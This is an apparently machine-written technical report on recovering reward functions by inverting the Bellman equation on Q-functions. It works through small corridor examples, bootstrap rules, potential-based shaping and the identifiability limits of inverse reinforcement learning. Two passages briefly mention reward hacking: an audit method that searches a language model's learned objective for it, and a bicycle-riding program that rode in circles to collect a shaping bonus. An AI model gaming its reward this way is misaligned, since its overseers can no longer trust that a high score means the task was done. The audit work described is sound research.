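# Recovering reward functions by inverting the Bellman equation on learned Q-functions

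## Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, and a numerical reward measures its success. Many of its methods train a Q-function, which predicts how much reward will follow if the program takes a given action in a given situation. The Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, relates these predictions to the reward. Researchers normally use it to compute a Q-function from a reward, but with a line of algebra they can also compute a reward from a Q-function and a description of how the environment responds to actions.

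People solve the Bellman equation for the reward in two situations that are easy to confuse, though both use the same definitions. In the first, an engineer has trained the Q-function on a real reward signal, and the calculation should recover that signal, up to training error. In the second, there is only a record of behaviour, such as the routes that drivers chose. The Q-function is then itself a guess based on those choices, and the recovered reward is a hypothesis about their purpose.

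### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, an agent (the learner and decision-maker) observes a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with a reward and a next state s′.

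The reward function r(s,a) gives the number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s. If this reward also depends on the next state s′, it is written r(s,a,s′), and averaging over the possible next states gives an r(s,a) again. The dynamics P are the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of each next state, given the present state and action. These probabilities depend on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means. Sutton and Barto regard this as a requirement on the state description more than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future.

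Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the agent's total from now on is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the discounted total. Discounting also keeps this total finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Other tasks stop at a terminal state, after which no reward arrives.

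A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Given a policy, one can ask how well an agent that follows it will do.

- The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards.
- The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than the value of its state.

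Reward and value often differ. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, so a clearly winning position in the middle of the game has a reward of 0 and a value close to 1. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might then find ways to capture pieces but lose the game. The reward should specify the task. Judgements about which situations are promising belong in the value function, so reading a Q-function as a reward confuses the two.

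### The Bellman equation and its three bootstrap rules

The total from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the total from the next step on. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

where E averages over next states s′ drawn from the dynamics. The equation has a Q on the left and a V on the right, so it needs a rule for computing V(s′) from the Q-values of the actions available in s′. This is the bootstrap rule ("bootstrap" because one estimate then rests on another). Three are in common use:

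- policy average: V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)
- maximum: V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a)
- soft value: V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The value of the next state can be calculated in three ways, depending on how the agent is assumed to act from then on. The policy average applies if the agent follows a fixed policy π, which need not be optimal. The maximum applies if the agent always takes the best action. The soft value applies if the agent is also rewarded for randomness in its choice of actions.

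With any of these rules, a given reward, dynamics and discount below 1 allow exactly one Q-function. Suppose the largest difference between two Q-functions is D. When the right-hand side of the equation is applied to both, the reward cancels. None of the rules can turn a gap of D between Q-values into a larger gap between state values, and the factor γ then shrinks the gap to at most γD. Two different solutions can't both satisfy the equation, because applying the right-hand side would leave them unchanged and the gap between them would stay at D. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the result for the soft value and shows that applying the right-hand side k times to any starting Q-function reduces the error to at most γᵏ times its initial size. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99.

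### The corridor

A small example illustrates this with numbers. A corridor has two states, A and B, and a terminal state T. In both A and B, the agent can choose "stay", which leaves it where it is, or "go", which moves it from A to B and from B to T. The agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing "go" in B and 0 for everything else, and γ = 0.9.

Take the maximum rule and work back from the end. No reward follows T, so V(T) = 0 and

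Q(B,go) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

For stay in B the agent earns nothing now and finds itself in B again, so Q(B,stay) = 0.9 × V(B). Could staying be the best action there? Then V(B) would equal 0.9 × V(B), which only V(B) = 0 satisfies, and go is already worth 1. So V(B) = 1 and

Q(B,stay) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

State A follows the same pattern, one step further from the reward. Going leads to B, and staying leads back to A, whose value is that of its better action:

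Q(A,go) = 0 + 0.9 × V(B) = 0.9

Q(A,stay) = 0 + 0.9 × V(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| State | Q for go | Q for stay | V | Advantage of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

Three of the four Q-values belong to actions that earn no immediate reward. They are positive only because a reward lies further down the corridor. To act well, the agent takes the action with the larger Q-value in each state, without needing to know where either action leads. Sutton and Barto count this as the main convenience of Q over V, since the Q-function already accounts for the dynamics. Recovering the reward from the Q-function, however, requires knowing the dynamics.

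The corridor fits on the back of an envelope. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. For problems of that size engineers train a critic, a network that estimates Q or V and has far fewer parameters than the task has states. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, shows how such training works. After each observed step from s to s′, it moves Q(s,a) a fraction of the way towards

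r(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′).

The agent does not need to know P for this, because it uses the observed next state in place of the average over next states. In a finite problem with one table entry per state and action, the entries converge to the true Q-function if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) stresses the second condition. Critics trained in practice have no such convergence guarantee. A critic's Bellman residual, r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a), is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the Bellman equation.

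### Random choice and the soft value

Under the maximum rule, the best policy is deterministic, apart from ties. People act with some randomness, and so do the programs that researchers most often want to study. The soft value allows for randomness by rewarding it. At each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus the entropy of its action probabilities, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. With two actions, the maximum is log 2, about 0.69.

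The form of the best policy follows from a short calculation. In state s the agent picks probabilities q(a), which must sum to 1, so as to maximise

Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σₐ q(a) log q(a).

Differentiate with respect to each q(a), with a multiplier η for the constraint, and set the result to zero:

Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0.

So log q(a) is Q(s,a) minus a number that is the same for every action. For the probabilities to sum to 1, that number has to be log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft value V(s). The best policy is therefore

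π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

the softmax policy. Putting it back into the quantity that the agent maximises gives Σₐ q(a)[Q(s,a) + V(s) − Q(s,a)], which is just V(s). The soft value is thus what the agent really can expect from the state, its entropy included.

Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = A(s,a), so a softmax agent's action probabilities directly determine its advantages but not V(s). The same formula lets us write the soft value as the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) under the policy. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses this form because it also makes sense for policies that are not optimal.

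The weight on the entropy is a choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang et al., 2017) multiplies the entropy by a temperature α, so the policy becomes exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α) and the soft value becomes α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α). As α approaches 0, the soft value approaches the maximum Q-value over actions. This report uses α = 1 from here on, which makes the soft value exceed that maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

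That can be a lot. State B of the corridor, with the same reward and dynamics throughout, comes out as follows under the three rules (the policy average is for an agent that tosses a fair coin between go and stay):

| Bootstrap rule | V(B) | Q(B,go) | Q(B,stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy average, coin toss | 0.91 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Soft value | 2.51 | 1 | 2.26 |

The soft agent mostly stays put and chooses go only about 22% of the time. It gets up to 0.69 of entropy for each further step in the corridor, and none after it reaches T. An observer who took this agent for an ordinary reward-maximiser would conclude that it disliked the exit. A Q-function is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that goes with it.

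Economists derived the softmax policy from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action carries a random bonus or penalty that only the agent can see. Kang shows that if these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities and the Bellman equation are identical to those of the entropy-seeking agent at temperature 1. Even unlimited data on states and actions cannot distinguish the two models, so using the soft value does not require assuming that people enjoy being random.

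### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard statement as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The data contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards. A simpler use of such data is to train a policy to copy the actions (behavioural cloning). *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's argument for inferring the reward instead, which is that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

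Transfer is the easiest of these claims to check in the corridor. Suppose we rebuild it so that go in A leads straight to T and stay in A leads to B. A program that had copied the old behaviour would choose go in A and receive no reward. A program that had the reward function and the new dynamics could solve the Bellman equation again, find Q(A,stay) = 0.9 and Q(A,go) = 0, and reach the reward through B. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) also contrast a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it came from, with a reward, which can in principle transfer to new ones.

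Economists want rewards for much the same purpose. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so researchers could not learn directly from past data how buyers would act under a lower tax. Instead, they estimated buyers' preferences from purchases made under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a reward model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

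Other users want to explain behavior rather than train anything on the reward. A health economist, for example, may study physicians' treatment decisions to find out how they weigh risk against benefit. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) proposes IRL as a way to probe the otherwise opaque rewards learned by language models trained on human feedback. *IR³* (2026) audits a language model by reconstructing the objective it learned in training and searching that objective for signs of reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing the task as intended. A routing service can judge its recovered reward by the routes that result, but an auditor has to trust the reward itself, even though several different rewards may lead to the same optimal policy, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

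## Solving the Bellman equation for the reward

Subtracting γE[V(s′)] from both sides of the Bellman equation leaves the reward on its own:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

An action's reward is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. Computing a Q-function from a reward can take many rounds of updates, but recovering the reward from a Q-function takes one subtraction for each state-action pair.

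The map from a Q-function to Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] is the inverse Bellman operator, which Garg and colleagues define for the soft value. Its output is the recovered reward, written r̂, and it is only as good as the Q-function that went in. The corridor's Q-values came from the maximum rule, with V(A) = 0.9, V(B) = 1 and V(T) = 0. Inverting them gives:

| Action | Q | Next state | γV(s′) | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
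| go in A | 0.9 | B | 0.9 | 0 |
| stay in A | 0.81 | A | 0.81 | 0 |
| go in B | 1 | T | 0 | 1 |
| stay in B | 0.9 | B | 0.9 | 0 |

The original rewards come back, because the subtraction removes the reward still to come.

### One Q-function for each reward

Could two different Q-functions give the same reward? Garg and colleagues prove that they can't, provided that the policy, the dynamics and the discount stay fixed. Their proof treats a Q-function as a long vector with one entry for each pair of state and action. Let Pπ be the matrix that replaces each entry with an average over what comes next, where the dynamics supply s′ and the policy π supplies a′. In this notation, which *SequenceMatch* (2023) also writes out, the inverse Bellman operator is

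r̂ = Q − γPπ(Q − log π).

The log π term comes from the entropy in the soft value. The policy-average rule has no entropy term, so it gives r̂ = (I − γPπ)Q, which *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses.

Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ give the same r̂, and let x be their difference. The log π terms cancel, so x = γPπx. Averaging can't enlarge the largest entry of x in absolute value, and the factor γ shrinks it, so x must be zero, as in the earlier proof that a reward has only one Q-function.

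Every reward also has a Q-function. With finitely many states and actions, I − γPπ is a square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero, so it has an inverse. Written out, the inverse gives

Q = y + γPπy + γ²Pπ²y + …, where y = r − γPπ log π.

Each y is a reward plus the discounted entropy expected at the next step, so the series is the discounted total that defined the soft Q-function. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the same invertibility for infinitely many states, as long as the functions are bounded.

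With the maximum rule, or with the soft value of the best policy, the policy changes with Q, so the map is no longer linear. The result still holds because a Q-function maps to r exactly when it solves the Bellman equation for r, and each r has exactly one solution under any of the three bootstrap rules.

Without the condition on γ, different Q-functions can give the same rewards. With γ = 1 in the corridor, all four Q-values are 1. Suppose three of them are changed to 5, leaving only go in B at 1. Staying in B then has a recovered reward of 5 − 5 = 0, both actions in A also get 0, and go in B still gets 1, so all four rewards are unchanged. In this second Q-function, B is worth 5 only on the assumption that an agent can always stay and collect the 5 later. This cannot happen if γ is below 1 or if no state can recur. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) proves the one-to-one result without discounting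 for tree-shaped tasks, working backwards from the terminal states.

The result also depends on holding the policy fixed. In the corridor, the same reward function produces one Q-function for an agent that acts optimally and another for an agent that chooses each action by tossing a coin.

### What the inversion needs

The recipe that Garg and colleagues give for reading off a reward is four lines long. It takes a trained Q-function, a policy if there is a separate one, and a next state drawn from the dynamics. Someone who inverts a critic from another team's training run needs to find out rather more:

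- the Q-function, on the scale of actual rewards
- the discount factor γ used in training
- the dynamics P, or sampled next states for each state and action
- the bootstrap rule
- the treatment of terminal states
- any clipping or rescaling of rewards or values during training

A wrong γ or P distorts the reward in patterns that need separate treatment. The remaining items on the list are mostly routine, but mistakes in them can be just as large.

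The value of a terminal state, V(T), should be 0, but a network outputs some number for any input. Agents take no actions in T, so training never corrects that number. If it happened to be 0.5, go in B would appear to earn 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. A subtler version of this error occurs with the soft value when code represents T as an ordinary state with a Q-value of 0 for both actions. T then has a soft value of log 2, which would turn a reward of 1 into 0.38.

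Time limits cause the opposite problem. When an episode stops at a time limit, its last state still has a value, and good training code counts it. Suppose the limit ends an episode just after the agent moves from A to B. Setting V(B) to zero would credit that move with a reward of 0.9, which is all of the reward still to come.

Rescaling rewards is harmless if it is reversible and was recorded. For example, if an engineer divided all rewards by ten, multiplying r̂ by ten recovers the original values. Clipping can't be undone. If the training code capped every reward at 1, rewards of 50 and 1 are both recovered as 1 and can't be distinguished.

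Some critics store values on another scale. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a critic on f(Q) for an invertible function f, so anyone recovering rewards from it has to apply the inverse of f first. If the corridor's critic stored square roots of Q and this step were skipped, the three unrewarded actions would each appear to earn about 0.05. Other critics, such as the one in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), output a probability distribution over future discounted reward, and Q is the mean of that distribution.

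### The wrong bootstrap rule

Suppose someone takes the corridor's Q-values, which came from the maximum rule, and inverts them with the soft value at temperature 1. State B then has the value

V(B) = log(exp 1 + exp 0.9) ≈ 1.64,

where it should have 1. The recovered reward for go in A is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.64 ≈ −0.58, where it should be 0. Both stay actions also come out near −0.58. Only go in B keeps its correct reward of 1, because it leads to T and no soft value enters the calculation.

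The soft value exceeds the maximum Q-value by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, so this error makes each recovered reward too low by at most γ times that logarithm. For γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.62 with two actions and 2.6 with 18. The corridor comes close to the two-action limit because its actions are nearly tied in each state. The error nearly disappears when one action is far better than the rest. If every reward in the corridor were a hundred times larger, the soft value and the maximum would agree to several decimal places.

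An error of −0.58 on every step except the last acts as a penalty for not having finished. In the corridor itself, an ordinary reward-maximiser would still walk to the exit. From A, it receives −0.58 and then a discounted 0.9, for a return of 0.32. From one step further back, the return would be about −0.3, so the agent would quit there if quitting gave a return of zero, whereas with the true reward it would keep going.

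The reverse mistake, applying the maximum rule to a soft agent's Q-function, makes staying idle look rewarding. The soft agent from the previous section has Q(B,stay) = 2.26, mostly from entropy that it expects to collect later. The maximum rule therefore gives staying in B a reward of 2.26 − 0.9 × 2.26 ≈ 0.23, although it earns nothing. For the coin-tossing agent, the same rule gives staying in B a reward of about −0.08. This mismatch is easy to make because many critics estimate the value of the current policy, including its exploratory actions, rather than that of the best policy.

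### Lucky and unlucky transitions

The inversion averages V(s′) over the possible next states, and often nobody knows their probabilities. A log of transitions shows only the next state that occurred. It is tempting to put that state straight into the formula:

Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

Garg and colleagues use this single-transition form and describe the result as a reward for the transition. This form is exact in the corridor because each action has only one possible next state. Kang points out that it's also exact in any other deterministic task.

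When transitions are random, the single-transition form gives the reward only on average. Suppose an action has zero reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The single-transition form gives 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45 if the agent lands in the good state and +0.45 if it lands in the bad one, and only the average of these is the true reward of 0. Because the better outcome produces the lower number, searching a log for the most heavily penalised transitions would turn up the luckiest ones.

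Garg and colleagues prove that the recovered reward's average over next states is correct. No stronger result is available, because the Q-function depends on the reward only through that average. If the environment gave a reward of +1 for landing in the good state and −1 for landing in the bad one, the action's Q-value would still be 0.45 and the formula would still give −0.45 and +0.45. When the next state is random, a reward of the form r(s,a,s′) therefore can't be recovered from Q-values.

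A new agent trained on the single-transition form learns the original Q(s,a) even if the transition probabilities change, because adding the discounted value of the next state to this reward gives Q(s,a), whichever state comes next. If the coin now lands on the good state nine times out of ten, the action is worth 0.81, but the agent still values it at 0.45. Training on the averaged reward of 0 gives the correct value.

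One way to estimate the average is to use a simulator to draw many next states for the same state and action. The two outcomes above have a standard deviation of 0.45, so about 80 draws bring the standard error down to 0.05, and about 2,000 bring it down to 0.01. A log of a large task rarely contains the same state and action twice. For that case, Kang describes training a second network to predict V(s′) from s and a. Under a squared-error loss, the network's best prediction is E[V(s′)], so one can compute the reward without a model of the dynamics.

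*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) fits a reward network directly to single-transition values, again with a squared error. It first clips those values to keep training stable, which can bias their average. For example, suppose an unrewarded action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The single-transition values are −0.81 and +0.09, and they average to 0. Clipping them at ±0.5 raises the average to 0.03, so the network learns a small reward for an unrewarded action. A loose enough clipping threshold removes the bias.

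Squaring single-transition errors also introduces a bias. Kang shows that their average square exceeds the square of their average by γ² times the variance of V(s′). For the coin-toss action, this excess is 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.2, and collecting more data does not reduce it. An analyst who used squared values to find the actions with the largest rewards would instead pick the actions with the most uncertain outcomes.

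### Critics that output only V

Many algorithms train a critic for V and never estimate Q. If π is the policy that the critic evaluates, averaging the Bellman equation over its actions gives

V(s) − γE[V(s′)] = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a),

where s′ now depends on the policy's choice of action as well as on the dynamics. The result is the policy's average reward in the state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the Bellman equation for V as a system of linear equations, which one can solve for V when the rewards and dynamics are available. Here the same equations run the other way and yield one number per state.

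For the coin-tossing agent in the corridor, V(B) = 0.91, and the next state is B or T with equal chance, so the expected next value is 0.455. The formula gives 0.91 − 0.9 × 0.455 = 0.5, the average of the rewards for go (1) and stay (0). For an agent that always goes, the formula gives the rewards for go, which are 0 in A and 1 in B, but the critic contains no information about the reward for staying.

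Plugging in the next state that follows a particular action does not solve this. Staying in B would then appear to earn V(B) − 0.9 × V(B) = 0.1. In general, this calculation gives r(s,a) − A(s,a), so it overstates the reward of every action that is worse than the policy's average and is correct only where the advantage is zero.

More information can make it possible to recover the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the average is the reward itself. If the agent follows the softmax policy of its own Q-function, then Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), so the critic and the policy together give every Q-value, and the Bellman equation can be fully inverted. Randomness in the policy is not enough, because the log-probabilities need not equal the advantages.

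One of the first machine-learning methods to recover a reward this way worked from V alone. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, studied problems in which the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays a cost for departing from the passive dynamics p, meaning what the system would do if left alone, and a further cost c(s) that depends only on the state. An observer who has p needs to find only c, so there are no separate action rewards to recover. If v(s) is the expected future cost, then for tasks that end at a terminal state the Bellman equation rearranges to

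c(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)), summing over s′.

Dvijotham and Todorov fitted v to observed transitions by maximum likelihood and then computed c from the formula. They also fitted c directly. On a grid world this gave the same answer but took about 20 times as long, because each step of the fit required solving the forward problem again.

### Any Q-function fits some reward

Control engineers had been computing costs from value functions for decades by then. Dvijotham and Todorov trace the study of inverse optimality to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964 and describe a design method that grew out of it. The engineer picks a function that guarantees a stable system, treats it as the optimal value function, and calculates the cost for which that would be true, without using any data about behaviour.

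The same method works for Q-functions. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) starts from an arbitrary continuous function Q, applies the inverse Bellman operator with the maximum rule, and shows that Q is the unique optimal Q-function of the resulting reward. In the corridor, we can fill in the table with arbitrary numbers: 3 for go in A, −2 for stay in A, 0 for go in B and 7 for stay in B. The recovered rewards are −3.3, −4.7, 0 and 0.7. An agent with these rewards would do best to stay in B forever, collecting 0.7 at every step, which is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. Solving the Bellman equation for the other actions also returns their original values of 3, −2 and 0.

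A successful inversion is therefore no evidence that the Q-function was right, since inversion would also succeed on an untrained network. Solving the forward problem with r̂ and comparing the result with the original Q-function does not help either. The two must agree whenever the dynamics, discount and bootstrap rule are the same, so the comparison can only catch programming errors.

Evidence for or against r̂ has to come from outside the calculation. An engineer who remembers that rewards in the corridor were never negative could reject the meaningless table because it gives a reward of −3.3. Logged rewards from transitions that the critic did not train on are better evidence, since they can be compared with r̂ directly after averaging over next states.

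Early IRL methods used the fact that almost any function of states and actions can be treated as a Q-function and inverted to give a reward. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes an algorithm that trains a classifier to predict the expert's action and then applies a "reversed Bellman equation" to turn the classifier's scores into rewards. The classifier picks the action with the highest score, much as an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

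In the corridor, scores of 1 for go and 0 for stay in both states would predict an expert's actions perfectly. Inverting those scores gives rewards of 0.1 and 1 for going and −0.9 for staying. The expert's policy is optimal for these rewards, but the actual corridor has no penalty for staying. Garg and colleagues credit Dvijotham and Todorov, and Piot, Geist and Pietquin's *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), with noting a formal equivalence between imitation and IRL through an operator similar to their own.

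### Trained critics and inferred Q-functions

When a critic has learned from a real reward signal, the recovered reward r̂ differs from that signal by exactly the Bellman residual, so r̂ is accurate wherever the residual is small. The residual is most likely to be small for states and actions that came up often in training. For an action the agent never tried, the critic's output is an extrapolation, and r̂ may be far off.

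The inversion recovers the reward the critic was trained on, which may not be the reward that defines the task. Engineers often add exploration bonuses, or shaping terms that guide the agent towards the goal. Suppose the corridor's designer had added a bonus of 0.2 for moving from A to B. Q(A,go) would be 1.1, and the inversion would give that move a reward of 0.2, without showing whether the 0.2 was part of the task or a training aid.

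A brief literature search in October 2026 found only methods that start from behaviour, and no published inversion of a critic trained on a known reward. The search could easily have missed work, but a gap would not be surprising, because whoever has the critic usually has the reward function too. The calculation would be most useful for a critic released without its training code, or for checking whether a critic has learned its reward signal properly.

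When a Q-function is inferred from behaviour rather than trained on rewards, the subtraction is the same, but there may be no logged rewards to compare the result with, and the Q-values are partly guesswork. A softmax agent's choices determine its advantages but not V(s), and the inversion needs V(s′) for every action.

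## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

A softmax agent's choices show only how likely it is to take each action in each state, however long we watch it. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this count to explain why n numbers, one for each state, remain undetermined. In the corridor, an observer has to work out four rewards from two independent probabilities, one in A and one in B.

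Researchers first described this freedom while working on a different problem, which was how to change a reward without changing the behaviour it produces.

### The shaping theorem

Extra rewards that engineers add to speed up learning can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

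Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus without this flaw in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add this to the reward for each transition:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back, so it no longer benefits from riding in circles. The shaped reward provably has the same optimal policies as the original, whatever the dynamics.

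The proof starts from the Bellman equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γE[Φ(s′)] on the right:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = [r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)] + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)]

The first bracket is the shaped reward. The last term is the discounted next value that the bootstrap rule computes from Q − Φ, because subtracting the same number from every Q-value in a state also subtracts it from their maximum, average and soft value. So Q − Φ solves the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. Since each reward has only one Q-function, Q − Φ is the Q-function of the shaped reward.

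Every action in a state has the same Φ(s) subtracted from its Q-value, so the ranking of actions, the advantages and the softmax probabilities do not change. Klassen's slides prove the shift for the maximum rule and note that it also holds for any fixed policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves it for the soft value.

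For the corridor, take Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. This adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward for moving from A to B, subtracts 0.5 from the reward for leaving B, and subtracts 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 from the reward for staying in B.

| Action | Reward | Shaped reward | Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go in A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| go in B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
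| stay in B | 0 | −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Although three of the four rewards have changed, the agent still prefers to go, by 0.09 in A and 0.1 in B. The soft agent also behaves as before, choosing go in B about 22% of the time.

### Terminal states

The theorem needs one condition, which is that Φ is zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the agent can collect potential on its last step and never pay it back. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping terms over an episode of N steps. Nearly all of them cancel, which leaves

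shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the episode has already started there. But its actions affect where and when the episode ends, so a non-zero Φ(s_N) can change which actions are best. In Grześ's example, one action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. After shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent heads for the wrong goal whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

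A nonzero potential at even a single exit can change the optimal behaviour if the agent can avoid that exit. In the corridor, with Φ(T) = −2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, going in B would earn 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the agent would do better to stay in B forever.

Grześ applies the same condition to episodes that a time limit cuts off. That is right if the training code gives the last state a value of zero. If the code includes the value expected after the cutoff, the last state isn't terminal and should keep its usual potential.

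An observer can also learn something about the general level of the rewards when a task has terminal states. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it doesn't affect behaviour. In the corridor, that potential would break the condition at T, and adding 0.2 to every reward does change behaviour, because staying in B forever is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, more than the 1.2 from leaving.

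### The converse for softmax agents

Shaping produces many rewards that fit the same behaviour. For a softmax agent, it produces all of them. The agent's log-probabilities equal its advantages, so the Bellman equation gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂, with soft value functions V₁ and V₂, lead to the same policy under the same dynamics and discount. Then the left-hand side is the same for both. Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

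r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = V₁ − V₂.

The two rewards differ by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their value functions. Both value functions are zero at terminal states, so the potential is also zero there, as required.

Kang credits this result to two sources. One is the work of the economists Magnac and Thesmar, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), which derives what they call the "exact degree of underidentification" of dynamic discrete choice models. The other is Cao and colleagues, who prove a version that also constructs the rewards. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal for an entropy-seeking agent and gives it v as its soft value function:

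r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

In the corridor, the soft agent's true values are V(A) = 3.48 and V(B) = 2.51, and putting these into the formula returns the original rewards. Any other pair of numbers gives a different reward that fits the agent's behaviour equally well.

The policy in this formula was arbitrary too, so any policy that takes every action at least occasionally has some reward that fits it exactly. This includes the policy of a program that follows fixed habits and has no goals, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent plans ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model is misspecified, meaning that the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, the calculation still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the one the agent has.

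*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the converse to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, behaviour also does not determine the rewards for anything that has zero probability under the agent's policy. Skalse and colleagues find that rewards are similarly undetermined in states that the agent cannot reach. The corridor has no way back from B to A, so a record of agents that all started in B contains no information about the rewards in A.

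### The advantage as a reward

The simplest choice in Cao and colleagues' formula is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s). For a softmax agent, this is the advantage. The shaping theorem gives the same result for any bootstrap rule. Using the value function itself as the potential turns the reward into

r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a).

So the advantage is a valid reward, and under it every state has a value of zero. An agent with this reward never needs to look ahead, because the reward for each action already accounts for everything that follows from it. Klassen notes that learning would then be easy, so approximating V is a good way to choose a potential, although an engineer who already had V exactly would have little left to learn.

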